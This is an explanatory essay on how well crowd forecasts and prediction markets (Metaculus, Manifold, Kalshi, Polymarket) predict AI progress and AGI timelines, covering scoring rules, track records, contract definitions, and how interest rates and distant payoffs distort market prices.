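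In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov said the polls made 10–20% fewer errors than the markets. About twenty questions were enough to start telling the better forecasters from the worse. The better ones changed their forecasts often and in small steps. People who rated themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate. Atanasov thinks this hurts markets, because traders have to judge when they know more than everyone else, and they often bet big at the wrong times.

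Metaculus's Community Prediction makes only one of the three adjustments, the one for a forecast's age. The retired Metaculus Prediction made all three, so it was much closer to the method that beat the market, and the experiment supports it better than the current forecast. However, the polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions, and an AGI question is at that stage for most of the time it is open. Those questions were long-running only by the standard of the experiment, whose seasons each lasted ten months, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

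The experiment did not settle whether cash would have improved accuracy. Atanasov notes that nobody had tested a market with strong real-money incentives and thousands of traders instead of hundreds. Forecasters may not need to choose between markets and polls. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019) that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was more accurate than using prices alone, so the prices had missed some of what people knew.

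### Were the AI forecasts "near chance"?

Metaculus has done worse on AI than on most other subjects. In March 2023, its track-record page listed a Brier score of 0.237 for the Community Prediction on AI questions, compared with 0.126 on all questions (lower is better). Giving about 51% to the right answer every time would have earned the same score. About 37% of the AI questions had resolved "yes", and forecasting 37% on every one would have scored 0.232. The Metaculus Prediction did much better, at 0.168.

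Critics called the Community Prediction's performance close to random, and Metaculus (2023) published a reply on 30 May. It argued that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions, and scored all the resolved ones it could find:

| Forecast | 64 yes/no questions (Brier score) | 88 number and date questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
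| Someone who knows nothing | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts given as a probability curve. It treats the curve as many yes/no forecasts ("Will the number be below 10? Below 11?") and averages their Brier scores.

Metaculus mainly argued that some questions are so uncertain that even a perfect forecaster would score badly. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). That is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 29% and 71%. When Metaculus simulated its 64 questions assuming the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, the Community Prediction still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

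This is a good defence of the site's calibration, but the critics' complaint was that its forecasts were "near chance". A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative, for example by giving every coin flip a 50% chance of heads. Someone who gave the right answer about 55% every time would score 0.207. That is better than chance, so the critics' description is harsh but not absurd.

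The evidence for Metaculus's accuracy is stronger on number and date questions, which include the AGI questions. The Community Prediction's error on these was 44% lower than the baseline's, and Metaculus calculated that the chance of doing that well by luck was less than 0.1%. The baseline is weak, though. It spreads probability evenly over whatever range the question's author chose, so anyone who can extend a trend line should beat it. In *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, Vasco Grilo, whose analysis had started the argument, compared Metaculus with a stronger baseline, a forecast based on how often questions in the same category had resolved "yes", and found that Metaculus was more accurate.

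The AI questions cover topics from export bans to laboratory funding. Metaculus warned that a good record across all of them does not guarantee accuracy on any one.

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a prize tournament on AI progress, which tested more of these forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. About 70% of the Metaculus Prediction's final forecasts beat a flat probability curve, but their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all number and date questions on the site (higher is better). The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer, while most Metaculus questions stay open until much later. Forecasts about two years ahead scored no worse than those less than a year ahead, which is mildly encouraging for longer-range forecasts.

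Metaculus and Hypermind also forecast AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, Metaculus was the better forecaster overall because the MMLU result fell far outside Hypermind's range. Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5%, even though combining two existing techniques would already have given about 74%. Hypermind did better on MATH, where its range was narrower and still contained the result.

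### Too fast or too slow?

The direction of past errors matters as much as their size for the AGI dates. Charles Dillon looked for a pattern in the errors in July 2021, when Metaculus had 259 AI questions, most of them unresolved. On 41 yes/no questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline, the forecasts implied that 17 or 18 would, and 11 did. A shortfall that large would have had about a 2.5% chance of occurring by luck if the questions were independent, but they were not, since one slow year for AI can produce many "no" answers at once. Dillon considered the evidence weak.

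Forecasts on the numerical questions showed no consistent bias, with eight results on the fast or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the other. But the forecasts were overconfident, as only two of the sixteen results fell within the middle 50% of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been.

Forecasters in the later tournament also showed no overall lean, but they underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Most of those questions resolved before ChatGPT came out or soon after. Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were closer, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had ignored the existing trend, and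 many had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that would invite scrutiny.

Since then, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most and AI researchers somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September.

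Todd's subtitle lists superforecasters, AI researchers, AI chief executives and himself as the people he scored, but not Metaculus, so his review is only indirect evidence about Metaculus users. He also found that most forecasters had been right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far. Together with the tournament, this suggests that people underestimate AI's performance on tests more than its effect on the economy. Both AGI questions depend on tests and demonstrations, so if Metaculus users share the recent bias, their dates are more likely to be too late than too early. However, a few years of fast progress could make many forecasts wrong in the same direction at once, just as a slow year could have done before 2021.

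### AI forecasters

By November 2026, AI systems equalled or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, including those in the Metaculus Cup, according to Alexander. This was a recent change. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten a team of the best bots by about 20 points on the Peer score, and in July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that humans had taken the top two places in the latest Cup, with a bot third. Some of the evidence for parity needs care. *The copier line* points out that ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws half its questions from forecasting sites and markets, includes the crowd's or market's own recent forecast in the prompt for those questions. The older studies compared human crowds with human traders, but AI can now influence both. Bots trade on Kalshi, and Metaculus's human users can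 ask an AI before they answer, although the Community Prediction leaves out bots' forecasts by default. AI may not help much with forecasts about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. By September it seemed to have solved one, according to Todd, though mathematicians could take several years to formally validate the result.

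## What the markets say about AGI

In April 2026, traders on Manifold gave AGI a 29% chance of arriving before 2029. In June, a Kalshi contract on whether "any company" would achieve AGI by the same deadline traded at 64%. The two groups may not disagree about AI, because the Kalshi contract depends on a public statement rather than on what a machine can do, which is the subject of the Manifold market.

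### Manifold's own markets

Manifold user RemNi created a series of markets on whether AGI will arrive before each coming year. *Will we get AGI before 2028?* describes AGI as AI that can understand, learn and apply its intelligence to many kinds of problem "much like a human being". Someone has to create and announce such a system before the deadline, but it doesn't have to pass any particular test. In the comments on *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, RemNi admitted to not having found a set of criteria that "really clicks" and planned to follow the general consensus. One trader there wasn't sure whether AGI had to match the average person or the best one.

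A later commenter said that the creator had left and that moderators would settle the series. In November 2025 a moderator linked the series to another Manifold market, on which year AGI will arrive. If that market rules out every year before a deadline, the contract for that deadline resolves "no". If it doesn't, the contract resolves "yes" only if the moderators also decide that the system meets RemNi's description.

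Prices in the series fell sharply in a year. In April 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?*, traders gave AGI a 34% chance of arriving before 2028 and 52% before 2029. By spring 2026 the chance for 2028 had fallen to 15%, and Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* stood at 29%. Some traders attributed the fall to fading excitement about OpenAI's o3 model, while another thought people had realised that moderators would be stricter than the market's creator. Expectations about moderators probably don't explain the whole fall, since Metaculus's median date for general AI also slipped by more than two years between early 2025 and March 2026.

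A stricter definition doesn't seem to change the prices much. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a score that weights ten areas of cognitive ability equally, on which GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 58%. In December 2025 its prices were 19% for 2028, 30% for 2029 and 44% for 2030, close to those in RemNi's series a few months later. However, only 11 people had traded on the Hendrycks market.

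The busiest of these markets is Manifold's *AGI When?*, with about 1,100 traders and 1.1 million mana (the site's play money) traded. It resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a long, adversarial Turing test. On 9 May 2026 it showed an expected year of 2046, which is hard to reconcile with everything else on the site. That figure is a mean on a scale that ends in 2050, at least 21 years after any date before 2030, so it leaves at most a 19% chance for the years before 2030. Earlier, when the expected year was 2031, a trader added up the prices for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%.

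Traders may think AI companies won't build a machine to impersonate people, as one commenter argued, or the displayed figure of 2046 may be wrong. In either case, 2046 isn't a useful forecast of when AI will match human abilities.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi's contracts settle on a company's announcement that it has achieved AGI, and nobody checks whether the claim is true. Solflare, a crypto wallet that resells the contracts, reproduces the rules in *When will any company achieve AGI?* The company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI; "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. At least two outlets on a list of news organisations must cover the claim. The company can be public or private, so a start-up could settle the contract with a false claim if it got that coverage.

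Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* has a narrower version, which pays only if OpenAI makes the announcement. These are the latest prices for each type of contract:

| What has to happen | Site and date (2026) | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 | Before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, loosely defined | Manifold, April–May | 3% | 15% | 29% | – | – |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Manifold, 7 March | 12% | – | – | – | – |
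| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi, 3 April | 15% | 26% | – | 44% | – |
| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi, 8 June | – | – | 64% | 71% | 73% |

The odds in these markets depend far more on how AGI is defined than on whether traders stake real money. The two OpenAI rows are the closest match between play money and real money. Manifold traders gave 12% to an OpenAI announcement before 2027, and Kalshi traders gave 15% a month later. The Information, in a report apparently from December 2025, put Kalshi and Polymarket at 11% to 15% for an announcement in the following year. The sites therefore roughly agree on the same question. But Manifold traders gave an OpenAI announcement before 2027 four times the probability they gave AGI before 2027, though the two readings are two months apart.

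Announcements can also lag behind the technology. A Manifold commenter expects AI companies to "go dark" once their systems start improving themselves, because secrecy will be worth more to them than publicity. In that case, a contract on announcements would pay out late or not at all. RemNi's markets have the same weakness because they also require a public announcement.

Announcement contracts also invite insider trading, because a handful of executives decide the outcome. Kalshi's rules bar anyone with material non-public information from trading, and The Information reported that AI companies were rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information. If insiders trade anyway, the price may better predict a company's planned announcements, but outsiders won't learn much more from it about what the company has built.

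### The same question on two sites

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* allows the closest comparison with Metaculus because it copies Metaculus's General AI question and uses the same criteria. On 18 April 2026, it gave an expected year of 2036. Metaculus's median at the end of March was August 2032, so Manifold's traders seem to expect general AI almost four years later than Metaculus's forecasters do.

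That gap may not exist, because Manifold's figure is a mean and Metaculus's is a median, and the mean is later than the median in a forecast with a long tail of late dates. A lognormal curve (a standard skewed curve) fitted to the median and quartiles of Metaculus's mid-2026 forecast has its mean in 2036 or 2037, about six years after the median. If the March forecast had a similar shape, Metaculus users on average expected general AI no earlier than Manifold traders did.

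The Manifold figure is also flimsy. It comes from 23 traders who had exchanged a total of 12,000 mana, the amount twelve new users receive for free. One confident person could move it by years. The Information wrote that Manifold traders considered AGI equally likely to come before or after 2036, which would make 2036 the median. It didn't name the market, and it may have made the same mix-up.

Metaculus's median date for AGI shifted earlier by almost two years between the end of March and mid-2026, so readings taken a few months apart can differ by more than the sites differ from each other.

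### Why distant payoffs blunt betting

Even a well-worded contract on AGI locks up traders' money for years, unlike a contract on next month's election. Suppose a contract pays $1 in four years if AGI has arrived, every trader believes the chance is 60%, and all of them could earn 4% a year elsewhere.

At 4% annual interest, a guaranteed dollar in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴ today, or about 85 cents. Traders who think "yes" has a 60% chance will pay at most 60% of that for it, or about 51 cents. They will pay at most 40% of it for "no", or about 34 cents. Since "no" costs a dollar minus the price of "yes", they buy "no" only when "yes" costs more than about 66 cents. When "yes" costs between 51 and 66 cents, none of them has a reason to trade, so the price can stay there even if they all think it is wrong.

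More generally, if traders believe the chance is p and a dollar today would grow to D dollars by the payout date, the dead zone runs from p/D to 1 − (1 − p)/D. Its width is 1 − 1/D, whatever p is. At 4% interest, the dead zone is about 15 cents wide for a four-year contract and 32 cents wide for a ten-year one.

The zone isn't centred on the true probability. If everyone believes an event has a 3% chance of happening within four years, "yes" can trade at up to 17 cents before anyone gains by betting against it. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, a blog post on this effect, concludes that prices below 50% tend to be too high and prices above 50% too low.

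This might explain an oddity in Kalshi's "any company" prices, which rise by seven points for 2029 but only two for 2030. Those prices imply a 19% chance that a company will announce AGI in 2029 if none has before then, but only a 7% chance in 2030 if there is still no announcement. It's hard to see why companies would become so much more reluctant. Either a long-dated price that is too low or a shortage of traders would produce this pattern.

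### Interest, loans and selling early

Prediction markets can pay traders interest while they wait. Kalshi does this on both cash and open positions, at a variable rate that was 3.5% a year in March 2026. For a trader who could otherwise earn 4% in a savings account, this interest shrinks the four-year dead zone from 15 cents to about 2. For a trader who expects 8% a year from shares, the dead zone is still about 16 cents. People who expect AGI soon may well expect even higher returns from AI shares, so the traders with the strongest views could be the hardest to attract.

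Polymarket pays 4% a year on positions in selected markets, with the stated aim of keeping long-term prices accurate. *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*, from blocmates, lists only markets about elections and political leaders, and none about AGI.

Manifold has relied mainly on loans. Traders can borrow back some of the mana they have staked, use it for other bets, and repay it when the market resolves. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* gives the example of a trader who values mana 1% less for each day of waiting and bets 100 mana on a fair coin flip that pays out in a week. Without loans, the bet is worth −6.8 mana to the trader. Daily loans of 1% of the remaining stake improve this only to −6.6, while interest of 1% a day improves it to −0.07. A loan can make the bet fair again only if it returns the whole stake at once. The example's discount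 rate is unrealistically high, but this conclusion doesn't depend on it.

In January 2026, Manifold tried paying 5% annual interest on positions, which it announced in *New financial system* (2026) and then withdrew in an update. Users had been creating fake markets to collect the payments, and the company thought people would notice promotions more if it spent the same amount of mana on them.

By April 2026, Manifold's interest-free loans returned 1% to 3% of a position's value to traders each day. Paying members could also borrow on demand at 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year compounded. Manifold caps loans on any one market at 5% of a trader's equity (the value of their positions minus what they owe). Someone with equity of 10,000 mana can borrow up to 500 against an AGI market, so a small bet on AGI in 2040 ties up little mana, while most of a large one stays locked up. Manifold also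 caps total loans, and one user complained that when loans carry no interest, this cap pushes people towards short-term markets, where the same borrowed mana earns a profit sooner.

The other way around the problem is to sell early. A trader who buys "yes" at 51 cents can sell as soon as good news about AI raises the price, instead of waiting four years. But selling early doesn't help a trader who only thinks the price is wrong. With a year left on the contract above, the dead zone has narrowed to 58–62 cents. Someone who bought at 51 and sells at 58 three years later has earned 4% a year, the same as in the bank. To do better, the trader has to predict how other people will change their minds, which isn't quite the same as predicting AGI.

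### Winnings after AGI

One Manifold trader argued that the only reasonable bet was "no", because if AGI arrived "we're all done for anyways" and there would be no point in having mana. Another replied that the first trader would still be alive and fine for quite some time afterwards.

This worry lowers the price a trader will pay for "yes". Suppose a trader believes that AGI has probability p, and values a dollar in a world with AGI at v times a dollar in a world without it. Ignoring interest, "yes" is worth buying only below a price of pv/(pv + 1 − p) dollars. If p is 60% and money loses half its value after AGI, the trader stops buying at 43 cents. If money loses nine tenths of its value, the limit is 13 cents.

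The bias can also go the other way. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI might value a payout after AGI more than usual and buy "yes" as insurance. If v is 2, this trader would pay up to 75 cents. Interest payments don't correct either bias, and neither bias shrinks as the deadline approaches. The announcement contracts are probably less biased, since a company can announce AGI without changing the value of money.

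### Waiting for points

Metaculus users also get no score until a question resolves, and the site's AGI questions may stay open until about 2200. Days after an early resolution count as zero, so if general AI arrived in November 2030, forecasts would have counted for only about 10 of some 180 years. A curve twice as high as a flat one usually scores +35, but in that case it would score about +2.

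On Metaculus, the delay instead weakens the incentive to work on a forecast. Forecasters there don't lock up any money, so they have no financial reason to leave a wrong forecast uncorrected. The delay makes every possible score worth less to them, but by the same proportion, so reporting what they believe still gives the best expected score. A forecaster who wants points would do better to work on questions that resolve this year, and those who keep their AGI forecasts up to date presumably do so out of interest in the subject.

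Doubts about the value of points after AGI could in principle distort Metaculus forecasts. On a yes/no question about whether AGI will arrive, a forecaster who thinks the probability is p, and who values points v times as much in a world with AGI, maximizes the expected value of their points by reporting pv/(pv + 1 − p), the same formula as for the trader. This mostly doesn't affect the main AGI questions, because they ask for a date. Almost every possible answer is a date when AGI arrives, so the points would be worth about the same whichever answer is right.

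### What interest rates imply

Investors have far more money at stake in bonds than in any contract on AGI. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used bond markets to test whether investors expected AGI soon. (The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know.) They argued that expecting AGI soon would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AGI to make them much richer, and no reason if they expect it to kill them, so in either case borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money.

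A textbook formula expresses this as r = ρ + θg, where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. The term ρ is impatience, which includes the yearly risk of dying before spending one's savings. With θ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds eight percentage points to the interest rate, and so does an extra 8% yearly risk of extinction.

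Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish wrote "AGI and the EMH". They concluded that either AGI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly wrong, in which case investors could profit by betting that rates would rise.

The interest-rate argument avoids some of the problems with AGI contracts. Nobody has to agree on a definition, and a household that expects the world to end can spend more now instead of placing a bet and waiting to collect. But the argument assumes that people who expect AGI will save less. Workers who expect AI to eliminate their wages might save more, because their investments would soon be their only income, and that would push rates down. Interest rates also respond to inflation, central banks and government borrowing, so a rise wouldn't by itself show that investors had come to expect AGI.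 If markets were right, Metaculus forecasters were decades too early, but if markets were wrong, low rates were not evidence against the forecasters' dates.
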